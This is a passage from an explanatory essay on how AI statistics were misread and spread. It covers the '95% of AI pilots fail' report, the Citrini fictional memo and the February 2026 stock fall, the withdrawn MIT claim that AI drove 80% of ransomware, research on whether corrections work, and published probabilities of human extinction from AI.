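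Nolan wrote that the report had "in part" sparked the sales, and also named remarks about an AI bubble by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Kahn reported that in the same week China told its companies to stop ordering one of Nvidia's chips and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a new model, both of which could matter to Nvidia's shareholders. On Thursday the S&P 500 fell for a fifth day, and the Associated Press's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday, 8/21/2025* (2025) attributed the losses to a poor profit report from Walmart and doubts about interest rate cuts.

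Kahn points out that earlier surveys with similar results hadn't moved prices, and believes investors already thought AI shares were too expensive and were looking for reasons to sell. If so, some traders may have sold because of the 95% figure, but another piece of bad news might soon have had the same effect.

There was even more competing news on 23 February 2026, when the S&P 500 fell 1% and the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell 1.7%. President Trump had announced the previous Saturday that a new tariff on imports would be 15% instead of 10%, and *Stock Market Update* (2026) notes that the morning's headlines were about tariffs. *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026), an Associated Press report, covered the day at length without mentioning Citrini.

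| Company | Fall on 23 February | Named in the memo? | Other possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk | 16.4% | No | A disappointing drug trial |
| IBM | 13.1% | No | New programming features in Anthropic's Claude Code |
| CrowdStrike | 9.8% | No | Anthropic's tool for finding security flaws |
| KKR | 9% | Yes | Existing worries about loans to software companies |
| DoorDash | 6.6% | Yes | No obvious one |
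| United Airlines | 5.2% | No | A snowstorm |

Small (2026) wrote in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* that many stocks "named in the report" had tanked, and gave Datadog, CrowdStrike, Zscaler and IBM as examples, but the memo names none of them. Anthropic's announcement better explains IBM's fall, which was its worst since 2000.

The fall in DoorDash's share price is better evidence that the memo moved prices. The memo calls DoorDash "the poster child" for businesses that AI agents could destroy, and neither tariffs nor a tool for finding security flaws seems an obvious reason to sell shares in a food delivery company. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the week's fall might be the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". It seems likely that the memo was part of the cause for companies like DoorDash. Linas's statement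 that the memo "moved the Dow 821 points" also attributes the effects of that day's other events to the memo.

### What a one-day fall can show

A fall of 1% in an index is too common to need a special explanation. If the index's daily changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1%, it falls by at least 1% on about one trading day in six, or 40 days a year. On most of those days, a journalist can find some bad news from the day before.

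Economists try to separate the effect of news from ordinary movements with an event study. They estimate how a share usually moves with the market and subtract that from its actual return:

abnormal return = R − (α + β·M)

R is the share's return on the day, M is the market's return, α is the share's usual return when the market doesn't move, and β measures how strongly the share follows the market. If α is zero and β is 1, IBM's abnormal return on 23 February was −13.1% − (−1.0%) = −12.1%. Something particular to IBM, or to companies like it, therefore happened that day, but we can't tell from this figure which piece of news was responsible.

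*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) includes an event study of that week. It treats 23 February as a separate date when the media amplified fears about AI, but excludes it from the main results because it overlaps with the next date, 24 February. The main measure is the sum of abnormal returns over the three trading days from 23 to 25 February. Companies that earn money from maintaining old computer systems did 2.6 percentage points worse than others, with a standard error of 1.3 points. The 95% interval runs from 5.2 points worse to about zero, so the evidence for any difference is borderline.

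The three days include the memo, the tariff news, Anthropic's announcements and a rebound, so the study can't isolate the memo's effect. Trading volume also roughly doubled for both technology service companies and the companies the study used as controls, so whatever drove the trading that week affected more than the firms most exposed to AI.

A deeper problem is that the method's estimates are biased when its model of ordinary price movements is wrong, as it almost always is (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu, 2025, *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies*). The bias is worst in volatile periods and when the timing of the event depends on market conditions. Both are probably true here, since a frightening memo about AI is most likely to go viral when investors are already selling shares in companies that AI might harm. A better test would compare DoorDash's share price with that of a similar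 company that Citrini didn't name, minute by minute as the memo spread.

The CHRO Association's *The blog post that rattled Wall Street* reports that Rupak Ghose asked whether one newsletter's power to cause a rout in a whole sector was now a bigger threat to markets than AI itself. There is still little evidence of that power. A fall in prices also does not show that anyone panicked, because every share sold had a buyer.

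### How quickly prices recovered

The broad market recovered quickly from both falls. WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday, 8/26/2025* (2025) gives an S&P 500 close of 6,466, above its level before the sharp fall a week earlier. Fortune (2026) reported that the index regained nearly three-quarters of its loss on 24 February 2026, the day after the fall that people blamed on Citrini. That fall had only taken the index back to about its level on 17 February, when it closed at 6,843 (*Stock Market Update*, 17 February 2026).

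Not every company recovered so fast. IBM rose 2.7% on 24 February but was still about 11% below its price before the memo. The rebound also had its own causes, including a large chip deal between AMD and Meta. Anthropic released more business tools that day, and this time shares in FactSet, a financial data company that one of the tools works with, rose 5.9%. Anthropic product news had coincided with steep falls on Monday and gains on Tuesday, so it would be easy to give a convincing explanation of either day afterwards.

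The S&P 500 stood at 7,708 on 19 August 2026, according to Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 8/19/2026* (2026). That is 20% above its close on the day of the 2025 fall and 13% above its close on the day of the 2026 fall. Neither fall did lasting damage to the index, but the recovery is weak evidence of whether the reports were right. In Citrini's own story, for example, the S&P 500 is still heading for 8,000 in August 2026.

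### Why the labels did not help

Both reports said near the beginning what they were, one preliminary findings and the other a fictional scenario, but many people who repeated the numbers left this out. "In a fictional scenario, the S&P 500 falls 38%" would have corrected Invezz's headline completely. But "preliminary findings show that 95% of AI pilots fail" still has the wrong denominator, and it doesn't tell readers how far the number might change or that it rests on two or three successes.

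The label "scenario" was also much easier for a journalist to find. Anyone could open Citrini's memo and see it in the first few lines, while readers of Fortune's story had to fill in a form to see NANDA's report. Invezz and Horner still left the label out, even though the memo was freely available. The memo's invented figures were exact and could be quoted without it.

Challapally and colleagues could have made their main number harder to misread by describing the sample in the same sentence, for example "of about ten organizations that piloted a custom AI tool, two or three reported success". Few editors would have turned that into a headline about 95% of pilots. Citrini could have put "hypothetical" in the title and said how likely it thought the crisis was. A stated probability, whether 5% or some other figure, would have given investors some guide to how much to worry, which the word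 "scenario" doesn't.

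## The withdrawn claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks

Another MIT paper from 2025 had a denominator problem much like the one behind the 95%. Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. In such attacks, criminals lock a victim's files, or threaten to publish them, until the victim pays. The working paper, dated 10 April 2025, came from Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan (CAMS), a research group at MIT's business school, and the company Safe Security. The trade press repeated the number in September, security researchers ridiculed it, and this time MIT withdrew the paper, in autumn 2025.

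### How an attack came to count as AI-driven

The paper reports 2,811 ransomware incidents and attributes 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled Threat Actors". Siegel and colleagues applied this label to criminal groups and counted every attack by a group they considered an AI user, whether or not anyone had found evidence of AI use in that attack. The paper's tables show where both totals come from.

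| Group | Attacks in 2024 | Counted as AI-enabled? |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | Yes |
| RansomHub | 548 | Yes |
| Play | 340 | No |
| Akira | 314 | Yes |
| Medusa | 199 | No |
| BlackBasta | 189 | Yes |
| ALPHV | 155 | Yes |
| Cactus | 93 | Yes |
| DragonForce | 84 | Yes |
| FunkSec | 74 | Yes |

The ten rows add up to exactly 2,811, so the total seems to cover only these groups, not all ransomware. By comparison, a report from the security company Securin covers victims of 117 groups, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Ransomware Report Finds AI Accelerating, Not Replacing Human-Led Attacks*. Play and Medusa account for all of the 20% that journalists later described as ransomware without AI. Yet the table is titled "Top 10 AI Associated Ransomware Threat Actors", and counting every group in it as an AI user would have given 100%.

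Elsewhere, the paper states that the top ten groups carried out almost 80% of all ransomware attacks. If so, the eight labelled groups carried out about 65% of all attacks (0.8 × 0.81), not 80%.

The paper offers little support for labelling the groups' attacks as AI-driven. It cites one source for each of the eight groups. For Akira, this is a web page whose title warns that the group is "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025". Although that is a prediction, the paper counts all 314 of Akira's attacks in 2024 as AI-driven. For four other groups, the source is a US government overview of the group. Only FunkSec's source has a title that describes the group as already using AI. Some of the counts also look doubtful. The paper attributes 117 attacks in 2023 to RansomHub, but the government advisory it cites for that group dates the group's start to February 2024.

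### Why the decimals meant nothing

Each of the 2,811 attacks is about 0.04% of the total, so the second decimal place in 80.83% is finer than the change a single attack would make. Relabelling one group changes the percentage far more.

| Groups labelled as AI users | Share of "AI-driven" attacks |
|---|---|
| The paper's eight | 80.83% |
| The eight without Akira | 69.7% |
| The eight without LockBit | 51.8% |
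| FunkSec alone | 2.6% |
| All ten | 100% |

A 95% confidence interval would not have shown readers this problem. The usual formula for a share gives a narrow range, 79.4% to 82.3%, because it treats the 2,811 incidents as independent and every label as correct. The only real judgments in the calculation were ten decisions about groups, and readers could not check how the authors had made them.

Even if every group were labelled correctly, the paper's method would not measure the share of attacks that used AI. Suppose all eight groups used AI, but each in only one attack out of ten, perhaps to translate a ransom note. About 8% of the attacks would then involve AI, but the method would still give 80.83%. Even those 8% would not be "driven" by AI if it only translated the notes.

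"About 80%" would therefore also have been false precision. An accurate summary would have been that, in the authors' opinion, eight of the ten groups studied had used AI in some way.

### Safe Security's interest and the trade press

Two of the four authors worked for Safe Security, one of them as a co-founder. Techzine reports that the company funded the collaboration and that two MIT professors sat on the company's board. The paper urges executives to adopt AI-based defences, including automated risk assessment, for which it cites a Safe Security blog post about the company's own work. A Safe Security speaker was also on a panel that Siegel moderated at the group's 2025 conference, according to the MIT CAMS summary of the event.

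The title page lists the authors' employers, so readers could see part of the commercial interest. That interest was a good reason to check the labels, the part of the calculation where the authors had the most freedom, although a commercial interest does not make a number wrong.

MIT CAMS's *Newsletter #59* (2025) said the researchers had been "able to determine that 80% of ransomware attacks are now powered by AI". A blog post from MIT Sloan then brought the result to the press. On 11 September, Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, assured readers that "This statistic isn't theoretical". The same day, Çelebi (2025), in *MIT Sloan*, reported that only 20% of attacks did not involve AI. The headline of TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* told readers to expect that share to drop further. Rosenquist (2025), a security blogger, treated a label applied to groups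 as a frequency, writing that attackers had used AI 80.8% of the time. Mugglehead described a sample of ten groups as "the world's latest ransomware attacks".

Journalists who reported the 80% claim mostly repeated the paper's title and summary, whereas those who reported the 95% figure had to choose between several versions of a finding, and some chose badly. A more careful sentence on the paper's eighth page, which attributes the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", would have alerted a reporter who read that far. But the main error was in the paper itself, so accurate reporting would have spread it too.

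### What the critics objected to

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). He monitors many of the ransomware groups and objected that the authors described nearly all the major ones as AI users without evidence. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, pointed out that the authors counted a group if it was known to use AI "for anything in any capacity", and never explained how they knew. Hutchins tracked several of the groups professionally and had not seen them using AI.

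Both critics also mocked the paper for attributing AI to malware from before the current AI boom. The authors present WannaCry as an example of an "AI-powered" attack. They also use Emotet and Ryuk to illustrate how AI helps ransomware spread, though they describe these as having "AI-like features". They treat LockBit's ability to switch off antivirus programs as a sign of AI. These examples suggest that the authors confused AI with ordinary automation, which is a good reason to distrust their labels. But WannaCry, Emotet and Ryuk are not among the eight groups, so removing them would leave the 80.83% unchanged, and the missing evidence for the eight is a more damaging objection.

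Beaumont also argued from the records of companies that investigate break-ins. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Beaumont as saying that attackers mostly get in with stolen passwords or through unpatched devices, and concluding that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". The records are evidence against AI running whole attacks, but weaker evidence against smaller uses, because a criminal could ask a chatbot to fix code or draft a threat and leave no sign of it. The critics showed that the paper had no basis for 80%, but they had no reliable figure of their own.

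### What stayed online after the withdrawal

MIT Sloan replaced the paper with a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Siegel promised a new version as soon as possible and said the main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare. This is a much weaker claim than the newsletter's "able to determine". The paper's data also don't show an increase, since applying its labels to its 2023 counts gives 82.2%, slightly more than in 2024.

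Visitors also couldn't tell from the note what was wrong. Someone who had read the 80% figure in September and went back to check would learn that an update was coming, and might reasonably expect a small revision, to 78% or 83% for example. MIT Sloan gave its blog post a more neutral title, which protected new readers but didn't alert earlier ones to the problem.

TechRadar's two articles show how a correction can fail to reach readers of the original claim, even within one publication. The same writer wrote the story that repeated the claim uncritically and the later one about its withdrawal. Pixel Envy noticed that the later story did not mention the first, and that TechRadar had not updated the first story or linked it to the later one. Sivesind's article still has no correction.

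Expedient's *The AI Paradox* (2025), a blog post from a company that sells cloud services, repeated the "staggering 80%" and credited it to MIT Sloan. The page is dated 6 November 2025, but its URL contains 28 October. The author may therefore have written the post before the withdrawal, which makes it at best weak evidence that people kept using the figure afterwards.

In October 2026, CBS News reported a similar figure in *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. The headline gives it as a share of attacks, but the first sentence gives it as a share of surveyed victims. A victim of five attacks could truthfully answer yes even if only one involved AI. Victims may also find it hard to tell whether an attacker used AI. The same problem affects a July survey reported in Palmer (2026), *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness*. Neither survey reuses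 MIT's data, but a reader who remembers the 80% figure could easily take the 84% as confirmation.

The paper's 80% figure described 2023 and 2024, and it doesn't fit later accounts of that period, although attackers' use of AI has grown since. In November 2026, *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following “Stagnant” Few Years* (Coker, 2026) reported a prediction by Bob McArdle of the security company TrendAI that AI would change ransomware significantly within the next year. That month, Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* described an attack run partly by a person and partly by an AI agent as the first of its kind that the security company Bitdefender had investigated. Yet Siegel and colleagues had written in April 2025 that AI was already "automating entire attack sequences". Baciu's case also means that Beaumont's "not a thing" is now out of date, so anyone who concluded from the withdrawal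 that AI plays no part in ransomware would need a second correction.

### Whether a correction changes beliefs

The continued influence effect is the tendency of a claim to keep shaping people's reasoning after they have accepted that it was corrected. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, demonstrated it with a story that Wilkes and Leatherbarrow had devised in the 1980s. Participants read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned that cans of oil paint and gas cylinders had been in a closet near where the fire started. A later message corrected this, saying the closet had been empty.

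The experimenters then asked questions that the messages did not answer directly, such as why there had been so much smoke. Many participants blamed the paint and gas, even though they could recall the correction when asked about it. They had used the paint to explain the fire, and the correction removed that explanation without providing another. When the messages also included evidence of arson as an alternative explanation, participants referred to the paint much less often.

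Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, disagree about how strong the effect is. Chan, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Debunking*, covered 52 experimental comparisons with 6,878 participants. They measured effects in standard deviations:

| Comparison | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| False claim against no claim | 2.41 to 3.08 |
| False claim with a correction against false claim alone | 1.14 to 1.33 |
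| False claim with a correction against no claim | 0.75 to 1.06 |

Corrections therefore worked well, but considerable belief in the original claims remained. If beliefs follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.75 means that the average person who saw both the claim and the correction leaned further towards the claim than 77% of people who had never seen it.

Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that misinformation had a much smaller remaining effect after correction. Their correlation of −0.05 corresponds to about 0.1 standard deviations, which would reduce the 77% to 54%. The two teams chose different studies, and effects in this field depend heavily on the material and the questions. Both found that corrections reduce the influence of misinformation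 but don't eliminate it.

Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections work less well if the false claim came from a credible source, if people had heard it several times, or if a lot of time had passed before the correction. All three conditions applied to the ransomware figure, which had MIT's name on it, ran in many outlets and stood for more than six months. Corrections work better when they are coherent and come from the source of the error. MIT was the source, so it was in a good position to correct the number, but its note contained almost nothing that could change a reader's mind.

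A replacement explanation would have taken two sentences: "The 80.83% was the share of ten gangs' attacks that came from eight gangs we had labelled as AI users. We did not check whether they used AI in each attack." Readers would then know where the number came from and would not have to wonder whether the claim was partly true. The evidence for this wording is indirect, because the warehouse experiment was about the cause of a fire, not a statistic.

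Some publishers hesitate to repeat a false claim in order to correct it, because they fear a backfire effect, in which the correction strengthens belief in the claim. *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) made this fear famous. In one of its experiments, conservatives who read that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2019) tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,100 participants and found that none of them backfired.

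Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020), in *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, reviewed the related worry that repeating a false claim makes it more familiar and so more believable. They concluded that neither kind of backfire was a robust finding. If backfire is rare even for beliefs tied to people's politics, a group like CAMS has little reason to fear that plainly naming the wrong number will backfire when it corrects a statistic about ransomware.

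### How long the change lasts

Porter and Wood (2021), in *The Global Effectiveness of Fact-Checking*, tested fact-checks simultaneously in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The fact-checks lowered belief in false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

*The Ephemeral Effects of Fact-Checks on COVID-19 Misperceptions* (Carey, Guess and colleagues, 2022) reports less durable results in the United States, Great Britain and Canada. Fact-checks reduced false beliefs at first, but the reductions did not persist in later rounds of the survey, even among people who had seen several fact-checks. People probably heard false claims about COVID-19 repeatedly between rounds, which may explain part of the difference.

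These studies followed people for weeks or months, but a statistic about AI can circulate for years. They give reason to expect a correction's effect to fade, especially if the original keeps turning up in searches, but they don't show how fast it fades for a number that someone read once in a trade magazine. A permanent notice on the original page avoids part of the problem because people see it when they are about to use the number and don't have to remember the correction.

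### How many people see it

A second MIT paper about AI was withdrawn more explicitly in the same year. Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics, had released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* in November 2024. It described an experiment with 1,018 scientists at a large American company, in which those who received an AI tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor praised it publicly, and newspapers covered it as rare evidence that AI speeds up science.

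On 16 May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked the preprint server that hosted the paper, and the journal that was considering it, to withdraw it. MIT cited privacy rules and did not explain what had happened, but readers could tell that they should discard the 44% figure rather than wait for a slightly revised one. The ransomware note, from the same university half a year later, left readers unsure what to do with the 80% figure. However, the paper had already been public for six months when MIT made its announcement, and someone who had put the 44% into a slide or a report would see the announcement only by going back to check.

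Evidence from retracted journal articles suggests that retractions come too late to reduce the initial spread of a finding. Peng, Romero and Horvát (2022), in *Dynamics of Cross-Platform Attention to Retracted Papers*, followed 3,851 retracted papers across social media, news sites and other platforms. After publication, these papers received more attention than similar papers that were not retracted. By the time they were retracted, people had largely finished talking about the findings, so discussion was mostly about the retraction itself. Coverage of the ransomware figure followed much the same course, with articles about the finding in September and articles about the scandal after the withdrawal.

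Scientists often miss retractions too, though they have more reason than most readers to check. Hsiao and Schneider (2021), in *Continued Use of Retracted Papers*, examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction. Only 722, or 5.4%, acknowledged the retraction. Some authors may have written their articles before the retraction, so not every omission is careless. Biomedical journals have formal notices and databases that flag retracted papers. Working papers usually have neither, so an even smaller share of their later users may learn of a withdrawal.

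How many people see a correction can matter more than how persuasive it is. Suppose that half of a number's readers believe it, and that a correction lowers this to 20% among those who see it. If one reader in ten sees the correction, belief across all readers falls only from 50% to

0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 20% = 47%.

If everyone who saw the correction stopped believing the claim, the total would fall to 45%. Showing the ordinary correction to two readers in ten would lower it slightly more, to 44%. MIT Sloan could have tried to reach those extra readers by asking the outlets that ran the story to add a line to it. TechRadar could have reached many of its own readers by linking to its second article at the top of its first.

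## Published probabilities of human extinction from AI

Researchers have published probabilities of human extinction from AI since at least 2016, often under the nickname "p(doom)". The numbers depend heavily on who answers and how the question is worded. Nobody can check them the way MIT could have rechecked the attacks behind its ransomware figure, because there are no past cases to count.

The newest large set of expert figures comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes it as 339 experts who give forecasts every month. In May and June 2026, the institute asked the panel about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the median expert's answers for two imagined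 futures.

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts' estimate of a 10% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 assumes rapid progress, and their estimate for slow progress is 2%. "Experts see a 10% chance of AI catastrophe" would leave out that condition. Someone who thought rapid progress had a 25% chance and slow progress a 75% chance would put the overall risk at 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. "A 10% chance of extinction" would also be wrong, because most of humanity could survive the catastrophe described in the question.

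"Catastrophe" has no fixed meaning either. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a 2026 study of 272 experts, counts a financial loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10% chance of causing one within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute calls $100 billion in damage, or 50 deaths, a "harm event". Its median expert put the chance of a harm event by 2050 at 62%, and the median member of the public put it at 35%.

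### One survey with two medians

The research group AI Impacts has run the best-known surveys. In autumn 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, or 15%, took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers to four questions. Nearly all participants answered the first question below, and the other three were randomly assigned.

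| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects of human-level AI, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same outcome because humans cannot control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

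The last median is odd, because extinction from losing control of AI is only one kind of extinction that AI advances could cause, so it can't be more likely than all kinds together. The 2022 survey had produced the same two medians, 5% and 10%. The second may be higher because naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

The doubling also looks more dramatic than it is, because people tend to answer in round numbers. Suppose 51 of 100 researchers answer 5% or less and 49 answer 10% or more. The median is 5%. If two of them change their answer from 5% to 10%, the median becomes 10%, even though the other 98 gave the same answers as before. In the real survey, the mean rose by only a fifth between the second question and the last.

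According to the abstract, the share of researchers who put the risk of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or higher ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the question. Shortening this to "experts say 10%" attributes the view of about half the researchers, or fewer, to the whole field. The median answer was 5% for three of the four questions. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gave the odds researchers discuss as "10%, 20%, sometimes far higher" and cited famous people who had given high numbers, but didn't mention the 5% median.

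Even the paper is wrong in one place, where it describes the same shares as people who estimated a "greater than 10%" chance. That can't be right for the question about control, because if the median is exactly 10%, at most half of the respondents answered more than 10%. The 51.4% must therefore include people who answered exactly 10%.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies to critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The low response rate is a fair concern, since people who fear AI may be more likely to answer. But the invitation did not mention risk, about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced AI also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that the result didn't come from people already deeply worried about AI, although it doesn't show what the 85% who didn't respond think. Grace is more concerned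 about the phrase "risk of extinction", because the questions also covered disempowerment and some respondents wrote that they had other outcomes in mind. Grace advises treating the forecasts as "rough estimates".

Other surveys have found very different probabilities. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, in which the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% when organisers of a Harvard event asked their audience a version of the AI Impacts question. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, and the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question.

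The format of the answer can matter even more. In one experiment, college graduates gave a median of 5% when asked for a percentage. Others first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million. AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents were confused in this way, because a researcher who meant 0.0001% would probably have typed 0% or 1%, not 5%. That seems right for researchers, who use percentages at work, but the experiment suggests that many members of the public have no stable number in mind before they are asked.

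### Specialists and trained forecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that brought together subject specialists and "superforecasters", people who have predicted short-term events unusually well. The participants debated for months, and the organisers paid them for persuading others. The median AI specialist's final estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the median superforecaster's was 0.38%. A quarter of the AI specialists gave 0.25% or less, and another quarter gave 12% or more.

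It isn't clear which group deserves more trust. Superforecasters have a proven record, but only on questions that resolve within a few years. The specialists know more about AI, but people who already feared it may have been more likely to work on it or to take part. Superforecasters don't always give lower estimates of harm, either. In the 2026 panel they gave the $100 billion "harm event" a 70% chance, more than the experts did.

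People have misquoted the tournament too. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute's summary, gives median estimates of 6% from specialists and 1% from superforecasters for extinction from *any* cause, including nuclear war and engineered diseases. *Expert Opinion*, a page that collects expert views on AI risk, presents these figures as the risk from AI. This doubles the specialists' figure for AI and multiplies the superforecasters' by about 2.6.

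### "More than 10% within the next decade"

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon gave no probability, but Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI under human control, agreed and put it at ">10% within the next decade". Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes the rest of the post, in which Hubinger called the risk from present models low and said the worry was superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself.

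The next day, Maxwell's (2026) headline, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, omitted "more than" before "10%", and the summary added that the chance applied "without proper safeguards". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opened with a warning about "this decade", which is Coxon's deadline, not Hubinger's. Chen's (2026) headline, *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributed Hubinger's number to Coxon and attached Coxon's date to it.

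Moving the date changes the claim a lot. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over the ten years to September 2036, the chance by the end of 2030, 4.3 years away, would be

1 − 0.9^(4.3/10) ≈ 4.4%.

If the risk is higher in later years, when AI is more capable, the figure for 2030 is even lower. So unless Hubinger thinks the danger comes early, the headline at least doubled the part of Hubinger's minimum estimate that falls before 2031.

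Hubinger's "more than 10%" also gave only a minimum, so it could mean 11% or 60%. Hubinger did not say whether the estimate assumed that governments or companies would respond, so Maxwell's "without proper safeguards" was a guess. GDN Online pointed out that Hubinger hadn't explained how AI would kill everyone. Short reports could still be accurate. Gaydio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* included "more than", the ten-year period and the low risk from present models in its first few lines. It also reported that the British politician Darren Jones had cited Hubinger in a letter calling for an international treaty on AI.

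Coxon's post drew anger, letters to politicians and, according to Axios, more than 110 million views. Axios called this an "online panic", which overstates it, but was more perceptive about why outsiders were shocked. Inside an AI company, it explained, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while passengers who heard Boeing's head of safety give a 10% chance of a crash would take it as a reason not to fly. The two estimates rest on very different evidence, since airlines can count crashes over millions of flights. But someone who sincerely believes in a 10% chance of extinction has as much reason to act on it as a passenger has to leave the plane.

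Some critics were angrier about the company than about the estimate. The computer scientist Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, read Hubinger's post as an admission that Anthropic was recklessly building something its own staff thought might kill everyone. Newport doubts that present methods lead to superintelligence, but would hardly have been reassured by an estimate of 5%.

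### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton researchers, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on any of these figures. In their view, a government that limits what people may do owes them an explanation, so a forecaster has to give reasons that a sceptic could accept. They know of three ways to do this and think all three fail for extinction from AI.

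A forecaster can reason *inductively*, from similar past cases, as car insurers do with the accident records of similar drivers. For AI, people have drawn on animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these cases shows how likely anyone is to build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

*Deductive* estimates come from a trusted theory. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause human extinction, but they have observed thousands of small ones and can use the relationship between size and frequency to estimate how often a huge one should hit. AI risk depends on inventions and political decisions, for which no such theory exists.

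That leaves *subjective* probabilities, which are guesses based on judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a forecaster's good record is enough reason to trust such a guess, because it may not reveal whether the forecaster exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one who reports it and one who never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to see from the usual logarithmic score that the first is better.

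However, they assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so that luck affects each score separately. If both answer the same questions, their scores differ only on events with a true chance below 1%. With true chances spread evenly between 0 and 1, the better forecaster gains an average of 0.01²/4 points per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.01/2. The number of questions needed for a 95% chance of coming out ahead is then roughly

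(1.645 × (0.01/2) / (0.01²/4))² ≈ 108,000.

If every question is about an event with a true chance below 1%, about 1,100 questions are enough in principle to detect exaggeration of small risks. This is still a lot, but a large tournament could ask that many. Narayanan and Kapoor also raise the harder problem that a forecaster who is good at forecasting rare coups or epidemics may not be good at forecasting extinction from AI.

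Narayanan and Kapoor add that numbers are also a poor way to communicate risk. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, cited a p(doom) of 15% as a sign of optimism about technology, while they would call a figure optimistic only if it were about a thousand times lower. In their view, experts express vague fears as exact-looking numbers, which policymakers then translate back into vague fears.

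They want forecasters to explain their evidence and method, and they praise the 2022 tournament for doing so. They think governments should ignore surveys that only add up researchers' guesses, but they do not call for a ban on publishing estimates. They accept forecasts of measurable milestones, and Narayanan co-wrote the paper that introduced the 2026 panel.

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026), a software engineer, asks AI company staff not to publish probabilities of human extinction from AI. Gold argues that when the public hears "10%" from Anthropic's head of alignment science, it assumes the figure is based on expertise and data. Gold wants staff to explain how things could go wrong without giving a number.

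### Reasons to publish them anyway

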